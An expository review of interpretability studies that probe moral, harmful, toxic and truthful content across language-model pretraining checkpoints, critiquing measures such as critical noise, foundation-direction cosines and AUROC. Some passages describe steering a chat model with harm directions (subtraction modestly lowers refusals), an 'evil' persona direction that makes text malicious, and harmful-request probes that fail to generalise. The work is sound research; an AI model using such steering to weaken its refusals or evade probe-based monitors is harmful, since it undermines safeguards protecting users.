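f is the layer's probe, h is the clean activations, ε is the noise and A is the accuracy. S is the list of noise levels, which in the latest analysis are 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. A layer whose probe withstands all of them gets the value 100.

Take a layer with these accuracies, which are invented for illustration:

| Noise level σ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
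|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Accuracy first drops below 0.6 at σ = 10, so the layer's critical noise is 10. The probe might have failed at 4, or only at 9, but the list has no noise level between 3 and 10. A layer's critical noise can take only seven values, and neighbouring values differ by a factor of about three.

Critical noise is a coarse measure of how far sentences typically lie from the probe's boundary. The probe computes w·h + b, so noise ε changes the result by w·ε, and only the part of the noise along w affects it. A sentence on the correct side of the boundary at distance d stays there with probability Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That probability falls to 0.6 when σ is about four times d. Reblitz-Richardson describes critical noise as sensitive both to this margin and to redundancy,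 meaning that many activations carry the same distinction, but unable to separate the two. For a linear probe, redundancy also acts through this distance, because each extra activation that carries the distinction can push the two classes further apart.

Distances measured in raw units depend on the scale of the activations. If every activation in a layer were ten times as large, the distances and the noise needed to break the probe would also be ten times as large. The layer would look far more robust without encoding anything better.

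### The raw trend and the scale correction

In raw units, critical noise falls a great deal after accuracy levels off, from an average of 18.3 over the 16 layers at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson had earlier tested noise levels only up to 10. In that test, critical noise fell from 10.0 to 1.8 in the early layers and stayed at the maximum in the late ones. This seemed to show that moral encoding keeps developing, growing brittle in the early layers and staying robust in the late ones. PyPI's *DeepSteer*, the download page for Reblitz-Richardson's software, likewise describes layers with high critical noise as having "robust, deeply embedded representations".

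But activations in OLMo-2 1B grow with depth. Their typical size (the root mean square, or RMS) is about 0.13 in the early layers and 1.0 in the late ones. Noise with σ = 1 is therefore nearly eight times the size of a typical activation in an early layer but about the same size as one in a late layer, so early layers would look fragile regardless of what they encoded.

To correct for this, Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations at each layer of each checkpoint to an RMS of 1, retrained the probes and added noise on the new scale. The downward trend disappeared:

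| Mean critical noise | When accuracy levels off | Step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral words, raw | 18.3 | 4.7 |
| Moral words, scaled to each layer | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| Moral meaning from context, raw | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Moral meaning from context, scaled to each layer | 4.1 | 5.9 |

Rescaling also removed most of the difference between early and late layers. In raw units, late layers tolerated up to 14.7 times as much noise as early ones. After rescaling, the ratio stayed between 1.8 and 3.1, and at 8 of the 37 checkpoints the layers no longer ranked in order of depth. Reblitz-Richardson does not claim that the remaining factor of two is a real difference in robustness. Rescaling equalises the overall size of the activations but not how that size is distributed among them. If a few activations in a layer are very large, they dominate the RMS, and noise scaled to it can swamp the smaller ones.

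The two moral-word trends also suggest that activations shrank during training. Raw critical noise is 1.3 times the scaled value at step 4,000 and 0.3 times at step 36,000, so typical activations presumably shrank to about a quarter of their former size. This estimate is rough because both figures are averages over layers. The raw trend would then mostly reflect that shrinkage.

The small rises in the scaled figures are not good evidence of growing robustness either. For moral words, the average rises from 13.8 to 15.0, but a single layer moving from 10 to 30 would raise it by 1.25, more than the whole change. The contextual figure rises by over 40%, although Reblitz-Richardson calls it flat. One layer moving from 10 to 30 and another from 3 to 10 would account for nearly all of that rise.

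So critical noise, once corrected, provides no evidence that moral encoding keeps developing between 8 billion and 76 billion tokens. Development may still have continued, because an average of such coarse values could miss substantial changes. The August follow-up summarises the June result as an encoding that "grows more robust throughout training even after accuracy plateaus", even though the raw trend is towards less robustness and the corrected trend is flat.

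Before step 4,000, critical noise rises steeply, but much of that rise reflects the same improvement that accuracy measures. At step 0, the probes average 0.59 accuracy without noise. A layer whose probe starts below 0.6 gets the lowest noise value on the list, so its critical noise has to rise once the probe starts working.

The contextual probe also shows why repeating an experiment may not expose this kind of error. Reblitz-Richardson would accept the raw decline as stable only if mean critical noise fell between steps 7,000 and 30,000 by at least 1.0 and by more than the spread between four random seeds. It fell from 4.65 to 2.46, with a spread of at most 0.84, so it easily met both conditions. Reblitz-Richardson offered two possible explanations, that the contextual encoding becomes more brittle or that a probe with an accuracy of only 0.77 has less room before it fails. The scale correction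 suggests a third, that the model's activations are small. Agreement between seeds doesn't rule this out, because every seed uses the same language model and therefore activations of the same size.

Reblitz-Richardson also ran the noise test on five checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Mean critical noise rose from 2.68 at step 0 to 5.14 at step 353,000 and then stayed near 5.3 until step 1.4 million. These are raw values with a maximum of 10, so the plateau is weak evidence, as further change would also have been.

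### Continued training on three texts

Critical noise is more reliable for comparing the same layer across models whose activations are about equally large. Reblitz-Richardson used it this way to test whether training on different texts produces differences between models that probe accuracy cannot detect.

The experiment started from the step-1,000 checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B, when the moral-word probe was still improving. Reblitz-Richardson trained one copy further on moral stories by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen, a second on repeated moral statements built from templates, such as "Stealing is wrong", and a third on non-moral prose by Darwin. The training method, LoRA, adds small sets of trainable weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

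Each copy trained for 1,000 small steps on about 2 million tokens in total, roughly the amount in a single step of the original pretraining. All three texts were shorter than that, so the models went through the stories about eight times, the statements four times and the Darwin text five times.

| Text | Length in tokens | Best-layer probe accuracy | Layers with low noise tolerance | Mean critical noise |
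|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral stories | 247,000 | 0.740 | 6 of 16 | 7.38 |
| Repeated moral statements | 500,000 | 0.750 | 10 of 16 | 5.63 |
| Non-moral prose | 420,000 | 0.750 | 7 of 16 | 6.94 |

The accuracies of 0.740 and 0.750 differ by only one correct answer, 71 versus 72 out of 96 test sentences.

Critical noise differs, but by less than the averages may suggest. All three averages are exactly what one would get if every fragile layer had the value 3 and every other layer had the value 10. For the repeated statements, ten layers at 3 and six at 10 average 5.63. In that case, the whole difference is that three or four more layers failed at the lower noise level after training on repeated statements than after training on ordinary prose. The count changes by one if a single layer's accuracy at σ = 3 falls from 0.61 to 0.59.

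Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to the model memorising the templates. Its training loss, the average penalty for poor predictions of the next token, fell from 5.5 to 1.0 on the repeated statements, but only from 4.3 to 4.0 on the stories and from 5.0 to 4.4 on Darwin. Memorising the templates might leave narrow features in many layers that let a probe classify clean sentences, but only by a small margin, so a slight disturbance could change the result.

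This explanation is plausible, but it is more about repetition than morality. The moral stories and Darwin differ by one layer, while the two moral texts differ by four. Training a copy on repeated non-moral statements, such as "Granite is hard", would show whether moral content contributes to the effect.

Activation size could still confound this result. Reblitz-Richardson argued that the experiment controls for it by comparing the same layers of copies that began from the same checkpoint. But the copies were then trained on different texts, and training can change the size of activations. Scaling the noise to each layer's activations would test this, which the paper lists as a limitation and leaves to a later version of the experiment with several seeds. Because the experiment used one training run per text and measured noise in raw units, the result is suggestive at most, but it is also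 the best remaining evidence that critical noise can detect something that accuracy misses.

### Angles between the six foundations

The August follow-up avoids most of the scale problem by ignoring length altogether. A probe's weights w define a direction in the space of activations, the one along which the probe separates moral sentences from neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of the six moral foundations, rescaled each w to length 1, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair:

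cos(i, j) = w_i · w_j

A cosine of 1 means that two probes use the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. With 2,048 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. A mean close to 1 across the six foundations would suggest that the model marks sentences as moral without distinguishing kinds of morality, while a mean of 0 would suggest six unrelated detectors. Reblitz-Richardson calls the range between them integration, meaning that the directions are distinct but have something in common.

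An intermediate mean cosine can be read as the share of each direction's squared length that comes from a part common to all six. This assumes that each direction is the sum of that common part and a part of its own, and that all these parts are perpendicular to each other. With a mean of 0.26, the common part would account for about a quarter of the squared length.

The cosine also depends on how one finds the directions. When Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the average activations of neutral sentences from those of moral ones instead of training a probe, the mean cosine at the first layer of the finished model was 0.41, compared with 0.22 for trained probes. Only comparisons that use the same method are informative.

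Across the early checkpoints, the mean cosine rises quickly and then slowly falls. The cosines below are averages over the last ten of the 16 layers, where the directions changed least when Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs.

| Step | Mean cosine | Mean probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 0.96 to 0.98 |

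Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the relations between foundations form early, before accuracy has finished rising. The cosine's lead over accuracy is small and appears only after step 1,000. At that step, the cosine has covered 43% of its rise to the peak, and accuracy has covered 48% of its rise over the same steps. By step 2,000, the cosine is ahead, at 89% to accuracy's 78%.

Some of the rise in cosine is also a side effect of better probes. At step 0 the probes perform at chance, so their directions are largely arbitrary, and arbitrary directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Even a probe that works has an imprecise direction when it is trained on only 64 sentences, which pulls cosines towards zero. If each estimated direction had a cosine of 0.8 with the true one, and the errors were independent, a true cosine of 0.40 would be measured as about 0.26. The early rise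 therefore reflects both a shared component forming and the estimates becoming more precise.

The later fall in the cosine is more interesting because accuracy is nearly constant during it. Shrinking activations alone should not cause this fall, because multiplying all activations by a constant doesn't change the angles. More precise estimates can't explain it either, because they would raise the cosine. The natural interpretation is that the six foundations gradually become more distinct after each is already easy to detect.

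This is the best evidence in the two papers that moral representations keep changing after accuracy levels off, though the change is modest and was measured in one pretraining run with one probe seed. Reblitz-Richardson did not follow a set of non-moral directions over the same checkpoints, so the same drift could happen to many concepts as training continues. The drift also seems to slow greatly. The cosine falls by 0.05 between steps 5,000 and 36,000, then by only about 0.03 over the remaining 98% of pretraining, to an average of about 0.26 in the finished model.

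### Whether the shared part is moral

The moral-foundation probes might point in similar directions only because they all separate striking sentences from bland ones. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way on the finished OLMo-2 1B, with 32 training pairs each. The probes covered sentiment, register (style of language), grammaticality, tense, number and topic. All six classified their test sentences perfectly at their best layer, but the mean cosine between their directions was 0.013, against 0.26 for the moral foundations. Resampling the pairs gave a difference of 0.223, with a 95% interval from 0.202 to 0.244.

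The mean cosine depended heavily on the choice of neutral sentences. It rose to 0.53 when Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts with the same 40 neutral statements, instead of giving each sentence its own neutral partner, because all six probes had learned to point away from those statements. The moral probes do not have this problem because each moral sentence has its own neutral partner.

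That result weakens one of the follow-up's replications. Reblitz-Richardson took 30 scenarios from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which psychologists had validated on human respondents, and found mean cosines between 0.42 and 0.62 in OLMo-2 7B. But these high cosines may come largely from comparing every foundation with one shared neutral baseline, the same design that gave 0.53 for concepts with no moral content.

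The main comparison also has a weakness, because harm, cheating and betrayal are all kinds of wrongdoing, whereas tense, topic and grammaticality have little to do with each other. Six kinds of illness or six kinds of weather might also share a direction. The cosine for the moral foundations is twenty times as large as that for six unrelated concepts, which shows that the model represents the foundations in similar directions, but not that morality is unusual in this respect.

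Reblitz-Richardson identifies a more specific alternative, that the shared part is emotional. Sentences about betrayal and cruelty are upsetting, while their neutral partners are not. Only one of the six non-moral concepts is sentiment, so the low average does not show whether different kinds of emotional sentence would share a direction. A set of probes for emotional but non-moral sentences, such as ones about illness, grief or winning a prize, each with its own neutral partner, would decide the question. Reblitz-Richardson did not run this test and leaves the question open. An easier first check would be to measure the angle between the existing sentiment direction and each of the six moral ones.

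### Why the grouping test could not reach significance

Moral foundations theory divides its six foundations into two groups. Care, fairness and liberty form the individualising group, which protects individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity form the binding group, which holds communities together. If a language model organised morality this way, its directions for foundations in the same group should be closer together than those for foundations in different groups.

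Reblitz-Richardson tested this by subtracting the mean between-group cosine from the mean within-group cosine, then comparing the difference with those for every other division of the six foundations into two groups of three. There are ten such divisions in total, half the 20 ways to choose three foundations from six, because choosing care, fairness and liberty gives the same division as choosing the other three. Even if the theory's division had the largest difference, its p-value would be 1 in 10, or 0.10, so no data could have met the usual 0.05 standard for significance.

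In the 1B model, the p-values range from 0.40 to 0.80 across layers, which Reblitz-Richardson rightly describes as no evidence for the grouping rather than evidence against it. The cosines are more informative. At layer 7, they average 0.265 for pairs within the theory's groups and 0.260 for pairs across them. Individual pairs range from 0.188 to 0.329, so the grouping accounts for very little of the variation. Resampling the sentences, as Reblitz-Richardson did for the non-moral comparison, would put an interval around the 0.005 difference and show how large a grouping effect the data can exclude.

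The closest pairs at layer 7 are loyalty and authority (0.329), liberty and authority (0.324), and liberty and loyalty (0.317). The theory puts liberty in the other group, but sentences about oppression and disobedience both describe people with power over others, so a model trained on text could well place them together. Reblitz-Richardson instead emphasises that an automatic grouping method puts care and sanctity in the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers, perhaps because both concern protection. But care and sanctity are less similar than the average pair in all three published tables of cosines, so the method may group them because both are far from the other foundations.

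*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar arrangement, using a different measure of distance on five foundations in 14 models. Care and sanctity are again relatively isolated, and fairness is closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models. Fairness is also closer to authority in OLMo-2 1B at each of the three layers with published cosines.

### The same measures in a 7B model

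Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis on the finished OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. Both sizes were trained on the same number of tokens, so the amount of text cannot explain any difference between them.

| | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine, range across layers | 0.216 to 0.274 | 0.193 to 0.244 |
| Mean cosine near the middle of the network | 0.262 | 0.240 |
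| p-values for the theory's grouping | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.30 to 0.90 |

The general pattern is the same at both sizes. The cosines are slightly lower in the 7B model, which could mean either that a larger model separates the foundations a little more or that the estimates are less precise. Only 110 of the 192 directions in the 7B model (six foundations at 32 layers) met Reblitz-Richardson's standard for stability under resampling, and fairness met it at just 7 layers.

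Reblitz-Richardson also clustered the 7B model's activations for moral sentences without using the foundation labels. The clusters barely matched the six foundations, scoring at most 0.032 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A probe trained on the labels can find a direction for each foundation, but the model's activations for moral sentences differ mainly in other ways.

The follow-up also reports that the 7B model is more robust to noise than the 1B model, with a mean critical noise of about 10.6 for the foundation probes, against 5.0. The two figures are not comparable, because the noise levels tested went up to 100 for the 7B model but only to 10 for the 1B model, which therefore could not have averaged 10.6. Both figures are also in raw units, so larger activations in the 7B model could produce the same difference.

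The 7B results come only from a finished model. They suggest that the arrangement of the foundations does not depend much on size between 1B and 7B, but they don't show whether the larger model reaches that arrangement earlier in training or whether its foundations also drift apart afterwards.

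## Probing harm, toxicity, bias and truthfulness during pretraining

Four curves from one run of OLMo-2 1B can't show whether other language models also learn moral distinctions early. No one appears to have tested the same moral pairs on another model's early checkpoints. But researchers have probed Amber, Olmo 3 7B and Pythia for related material (harmful requests, toxic statements, stereotypes and falsehoods), and some also checked how well a probe does on an untrained network.

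### Five kinds of content in Amber

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) were the first to follow such content through a whole pretraining run, in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*. For each of five datasets, they trained a linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Amber's 360 checkpoints, for a total of 11,520 probes per dataset. Each probe used the activations of a text's last token instead of an average over all tokens.

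| Dataset | What the probe has to separate |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Questions followed by a true answer or a false one |
| ToxiGen | Toxic or benign statements about 13 minority groups |
| ConfAIde, extended with examples from GPT-4 | Texts that do or do not involve a privacy violation |
| StereoSet | Sentences that do or do not express a stereotype |
| SST-2, altered | Sentences with or without random changes between capital and small letters |

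SST-2 is normally a test of sentiment, but here the label records only whether someone tampered with the letters.

On all five datasets, accuracy rises early in pretraining and then fluctuates. It is highest in layers near the middle of the network. Qian and colleagues plot these curves without naming an onset step, and they found the same pattern in an earlier OLMo model with 7B parameters. The early rise and plateau therefore also occur in models other than OLMo-2 1B and on data other than Reblitz-Richardson's sentences.

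This pattern isn't specific to moral content either, since the altered-letter probes follow the same course. A general improvement in how the model represents text could produce all five curves, as we would expect if moral knowledge grows with general ability.

The Amber curves are less useful for dating the rise. The first released checkpoint comes after 3.5 billion tokens, and in OLMo-2 1B the moral-word probe had roughly caught up with its word-only baseline by 4.2 billion. Much of the rise for easy content may therefore have happened before the first Amber checkpoint. Qian and colleagues also report no probe scores for an untrained network, so it's unclear how much of the early accuracy came from training.

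### Fitting and compression

Qian and colleagues also estimated mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about one quantity by observing another. Let X be the activations at the first layer, which stand in for the text, T the activations at a later layer, and Y the label. I(T, X) measures how much information the later layer retains about the text, and I(T, Y) measures how much it contains about the label.

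I(T, X) and I(T, Y) both rise at first. I(T, X) then falls for the rest of pretraining while I(T, Y) keeps rising, apart from some fluctuation on ToxiGen. Qian and colleagues call these two phases fitting and compression. In their interpretation, the model first learns to carry a text's content through its layers, and later discards detail while keeping what is relevant to the label.

The fitting phase is short. In the released checkpoints, I(T, X) only fell, which contradicted earlier work on other neural networks. Qian and colleagues therefore retrained the model from random weights up to the first checkpoint, saving extra copies along the way, and found that I(T, X) rose within the first 3.5 billion tokens.

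These phases differ from those in the stages hypothesis, which predicts that different kinds of moral content rise at different times. Here all five datasets, including the one about letters, go through the same two phases. The long rise in I(T, Y) looks more like smooth growth and continues after probe accuracy stops improving.

Activation size could distort these estimates, as it distorted critical noise. Mutual information is hard to compute for thousands of activations, so Qian and colleagues used a substitute called HSIC. It checks whether texts that are close together in T are also close together in X, or share a label. The closeness of texts i and j in T is

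k(i, j) = exp(−|t_i − t_j|² / 2σ²)

where σ is a fixed distance, chosen by a search between 50 and 400. If all activations become much smaller than σ, every k approaches 1 and HSIC falls towards zero, although the network has lost no information. If they become much larger than σ, every k between different texts approaches 0 and HSIC is again small. A steady change in scale could therefore produce a rise and then a fall. It would not so easily explain why I(T, Y) rises while I(T, X) falls, so the growing link to the label is the safer half of the result.

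### Harmful requests in Olmo 3 7B

Maruyama and Pace studied harmful requests in a 2026 report posted on the online forum LessWrong, which they describe as exploratory and not a conventional paper. Many of the numbers are approximate because they present most results as plots. They used 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B: 28 from the main pretraining stage, seven from the two shorter stages after it, the finished base model, and three versions with further training as a chatbot. Each training step covers about 4.2 million tokens, so step 1,000 corresponds to about 4.2 billion tokens and step 100,000 to about 420 billion.

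Maruyama and Pace took harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset sorted by type of harm, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions for an assistant. They used seven categories of harm, with 1,000 training prompts and about 150 test prompts in each. At every checkpoint, they subtracted the average activations of the harmless prompts from those of the harmful ones to get a direction. They rated a new prompt as more harmful the further its activations lay along that direction.

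They scored each direction by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The 150 harmful and 150 harmless test prompts form 22,500 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is not directly comparable with accuracy, which requires a cutoff between the classes. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.82, and Reblitz-Richardson's onset threshold of 0.70 accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77.

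All categories have an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher near step 0, when the weights are still random. By Reblitz-Richardson's criterion, harmfulness would have an onset before training began.

### How random weights can separate harmful from harmless

In an untrained network, each token's list of numbers is random, and two such lists, like two random probe directions, are nearly perpendicular.

In a simplified picture, a prompt's activations are just the average of its words' random lists. Let p_v be the frequency of word v in the harmful training prompts and q_v its frequency in the harmless ones. The harmfulness direction is then the sum of every word's list multiplied by (p_v − q_v). Because the lists are nearly perpendicular, a new prompt's score comes out close to

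score = Σ n_v (p_v − q_v)

where n_v is the share of the prompt's words that are v. So the direction works as a word list, with each word weighted by how much more often it occurs in harmful prompts. It doesn't need to contain only sinister words. If harmful prompts are mostly questions and harmless ones often begin with "Write" or "Describe", then "how" will count towards harm and "write" against it.

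Maruyama and Pace tested this explanation by changing the test prompts while keeping the same directions. In one test, a language model rewrote the prompts in different vocabulary. Two other tests used prompts from *False Sense of Security* (2025), which argues that probes for malicious requests fail to generalise. One paired harmful requests with harmless versions that keep the same sentence structure, and the other paired them with paraphrases of those harmless versions.

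| Test prompts | AUROC at or near initialization |
|---|---|
| Same datasets as in training | About 0.9 or higher |
| Reworded | About 0.6 to 0.8 in some categories, near the maximum for violence and privacy |
| Harmless versions with the same structure | Near chance |
| Harmless versions paraphrased | Elevated again |

An earlier draft by Maruyama and Pace reports an AUROC of about 0.5 to 0.7 for the prompts with matching structure. AUROC on this test also comes closest to the steady rise during training expected from learning.

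The matched prompts still differ in their harmful words, so a word list with "bomb" in it should have some success at separating a request about bombs from one about birdhouses. The score nevertheless drops close to chance, which suggests that much of the original 0.9 came from the form of the prompts and their ordinary vocabulary. High scores return when paraphrasing makes the harmless prompts differ in form again, which supports this interpretation.

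Rewording is a weaker control. Violence and privacy kept nearly perfect scores on random weights, so the rewritten prompts must still contain some clue unrelated to meaning. That clue may come from the published rewriting instructions, which require the language model to match the training set's length and punctuation only for harmful prompts, and allow obscure slang only for those prompts. Comparing the lengths of the rewritten harmful and harmless prompts would be a quick check.

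### Seven categories with nearly the same curve

On the original test prompts, the AUROC curves of all seven harm categories nearly overlap throughout training. Maruyama and Pace infer that global changes in the model's activations drive the curves, rather than separate learning about violence, fraud or discrimination. To support this, they found that the average activations of the harmful and harmless prompts shift at the same checkpoints as the curves.

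The overlap of the AUROC curves is weak evidence for this, because scores near the maximum can't differ much. On the reworded prompts, where scores are further from the maximum, the categories do differ. All seven directions also use the same source of harmless prompts, so any change in how the model represents ordinary instructions would shift them all at once.

This shared comparison also affects the angles between categories, as it did for Reblitz-Richardson's non-moral concepts. Maruyama and Pace report that each category's angle to a general harm direction changes sharply until about step 1,000 and then stays fairly stable for the rest of pretraining. Violence and non-violent crime lie close to general harm and privacy lies far from it, which resembles the early layout of the moral foundations in OLMo-2 1B. But even if the average activations for the seven categories and for the harmless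 prompts were all perpendicular and equally long, any two harm directions would have a cosine of 0.5, and each would have a cosine of about 0.76 with general harm, which is an average that includes it. The categories are also already grouped at step 0, so some of the grouping comes from shared vocabulary or sentence form.

### Controls with random labels and untrained networks

Maruyama and Pace also checked whether their procedure could find a harm direction where there was none. They shuffled the labels of the training prompts, computed a new direction, and scored it on the correctly labelled test set. Over 20 repeats, AUROC averaged 0.512, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so the procedure does not produce high scores by itself.

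However, individual repeats varied widely at later checkpoints, where harmful and harmless prompts form two tight, well-separated groups. If a shuffle puts slightly more harmful prompts in one class, the difference between the class averages will point along the line between the groups, and the AUROC will be very high or very low, depending on which class has more. A researcher who shuffled the labels only once could easily be misled.

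Shuffling labels can't show whether a probe relies on shortcuts, because it breaks the labels' link to sentence form as well as to meaning. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a different control task, which assigns each word a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word appears. A probe can pass this task only by memorising words, so its score shows how much it can memorise.

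Testing probes on an untrained network exposes shortcuts, and the probes don't always score high. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) applied four kinds of probe to statements about animals in Llama 3.1 8B. Their AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 for all four with the trained weights. In a well-balanced dataset, the same words appear in true and false statements and only their combination determines which are true, so knowing which words a statement contains helps a probe little.

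Reblitz-Richardson's moral pairs are closer to this case than to the harmful requests, since the probes scored only slightly above chance at step 0. The later rise in scores must therefore come largely from training. But training may only make words easier to tell apart, so comparing against an untrained network can't replace the word-only baseline.

### Truth in Pythia

No published study appears to have probed for moral or harmful content across Pythia's checkpoints. The closest experiment is on truth, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), which used 15 checkpoints of the 6.9B model. Each input contains four factual statements in a row, and the first three are either all true or all false. The probe classifies them as true or false, and a separate test measures how often the model completes the fourth statement correctly.

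| Step | Tokens | Probe AUROC | Last statement completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.383 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.467 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 0.587 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 0.667 | 55% |
| 20,000 | 42 billion | 0.754 | 66% |
| 60,000 | 126 billion | 0.802 | 77% |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 0.831 | 88% |

The rise is gradual. Single values are noisy. The score with random weights is well below chance, and between steps 120,000 and 143,000 the AUROC dips from 0.835 to 0.783 and recovers. At 21 billion tokens, the probe is only about halfway from chance to its final score, whereas the score on the held-out moral test in OLMo-2 1B had nearly levelled off by 19 billion. The comparison is rough because the models, data and scores differ. But a slower rise for truth makes sense, because a model can't tell true contexts from false ones until it has learned the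 facts, and at 21 billion tokens this model completed only 55% of them.

Maruyama and Pace also tested a truth direction in Olmo 3 7B, using statements about cities. Its AUROC starts lower than that of the harm directions and rises during pretraining. They suspect that this reflects the datasets more than the concepts, and the results for untrained Llama networks support that explanation.

### When a direction begins to affect behavior

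Maruyama and Pace also tested whether their harm directions influence what a model does. They used steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it writes. They added directions from six checkpoints to the finished chat model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, as it answered a mix of harmful and harmless questions, and a second language model counted the refusals. Without steering, the chat model refused about 31% of the questions.

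Directions from the earliest checkpoints made the chat model's answers incoherent or, after rescaling, had no reliable effect on refusals. Adding a direction from about step 100,000 or later raised the refusal rate, sometimes to nearly 100%, while subtracting it lowered the rate only modestly. The rate probably rises because the model treats the altered activations as a sign of a harmful request, which its later training taught it to refuse. The weaker effect of subtraction suggests that refusal also depends on other things.

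Qian and colleagues had similar success with a truthfulness direction from a single Amber checkpoint halfway through pretraining. Adding it to the chat version of Amber raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 39% to 73%, compared with 70% for a direction from the chat version itself.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence from much earlier in pretraining. The study had 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B continue stories about a character called Alex, whom the prompt described as either malicious or kind. Subtracting the average activations for the kind continuations from those for the malicious ones gave an "evil" direction. Adding this direction to the same checkpoint's activations made its text about neutral situations more malicious. This worked from 0.22% of the way through pretraining (roughly 13 billion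 tokens, or step 3,000), when the effect was already near its maximum. Earlier checkpoints could not write coherently enough for the method, so the direction may have existed sooner.

The two results may not conflict, even though steps 3,000 and 100,000 are far apart. Only six checkpoints cover all of training, so harm directions may have become usable well before step 100,000. The early harm directions also mix harm with sentence form, while the evil direction comes from the same situations with two descriptions of Alex. The behaviors differ too, since developers train chat models to refuse requests, whereas malicious characters are common in ordinary text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that early evil directions could also steer the finished chat model, though less strongly than later ones. In a second model, Apertus-8B, evil directions from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no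 effect on the chat version.

The same study tracked three other traits, which did not develop together. The direction for humor barely worked even at the end of pretraining. This is another reason not to treat the overlapping harm curves as evidence that all such content develops together.

### Harmful content and wrong acts

Even a perfect harm probe would not show that a model knows which acts are wrong. A question about how detectives investigate poisonings shares its subject with a request for an untraceable poison, but asking it is not wrong. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested harmful-request probes from base models in four model families. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly beat a baseline that used only the words. On an independent set, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged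 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. If probes on finished base models make this mistake so often, a high score at an early checkpoint is poor evidence that the model recognises more than how harmful prompts sound.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gives a language model labelled examples of obviously true or false claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan, then tests it on surprising truths and common misconceptions. A model that goes by what sounds true will do badly on this test. Performance switches back and forth during pretraining instead of improving steadily. The test uses the model's answers and not a probe, but it shows that more training does not reliably lead a model to judge claims by whether they are true instead of how they sound.

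Most labels in these studies also concern something other than wrongdoing. For example, a false answer in TruthfulQA may be an honest mistake, and a stereotype can be flattering. The privacy texts in the Amber study come closest to moral norms, because whether sharing information is a violation depends on who shares what with whom. A comparable test for harmful requests would keep the subject fixed and change only what makes the act wrong, such as whether someone asks how to get into their own locked car or a neighbour's. Running such pairs on the early checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, with an untrained network and a word-only classifier for comparison, would show whether the early rise in OLMo-2 1B also occurs in a larger model.

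## Prompted moral judgments, and whether models use what probes find

Researchers can test whether a moral distinction that a probe detects affects what a model writes by asking the model for verdicts, or by changing its activations and checking whether the verdicts change. Both are harder with a base model than with a chatbot because a base model only continues text. Researchers have to write a prompt whose continuation amounts to a verdict.

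### How to get a verdict from a base model

The most common method is to compare the probabilities of fixed answers. The researcher ends the prompt just before the answer and looks up the probability the model gives to each candidate for the next word. With "True" and "False" as candidates, the score is

z = log P(True) − log P(False)

and a positive z counts as "True". The candidates can also be letters that stand for printed options, or whole sentences. For whole sentences, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of the tokens and usually corrects for length, because longer answers are less probable.

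A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the question. These show the model that a verdict comes next and which words to use for it. They also contain information about right and wrong, so a higher score may partly reflect what the model learned from the prompt.

Free generation means letting the model write an answer and then extracting its verdict. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) does this with chat models, asking which option a character should choose and why, and collecting nine answers to each question. A base model given the same question might continue with a second question or change the subject, so the study scores base models by the probabilities they assign to the option letters, under eight orders of the options. If the letters together receive less than half of the probability, it treats the model as not engaging with the options.

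Question format still matters after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested three instruction-tuned models on questions about cause and effect. Their answers were far more decisive when they chose between two lettered options than between "Yes" and "No".

### A worked example

Suppose an early checkpoint reads two short stories. In one, the narrator feeds a neighbour's dog expired meat. In the other, the narrator feeds it the food that the neighbour left out. Each story ends with the claim that the narrator did something clearly wrong, followed by "I think this claim is". The probabilities for the next word are invented for illustration:

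| Next word | Expired meat | Food left out |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| False | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Anything else | 0.972 | 0.978 |
| z | 0.92 | 0.18 |

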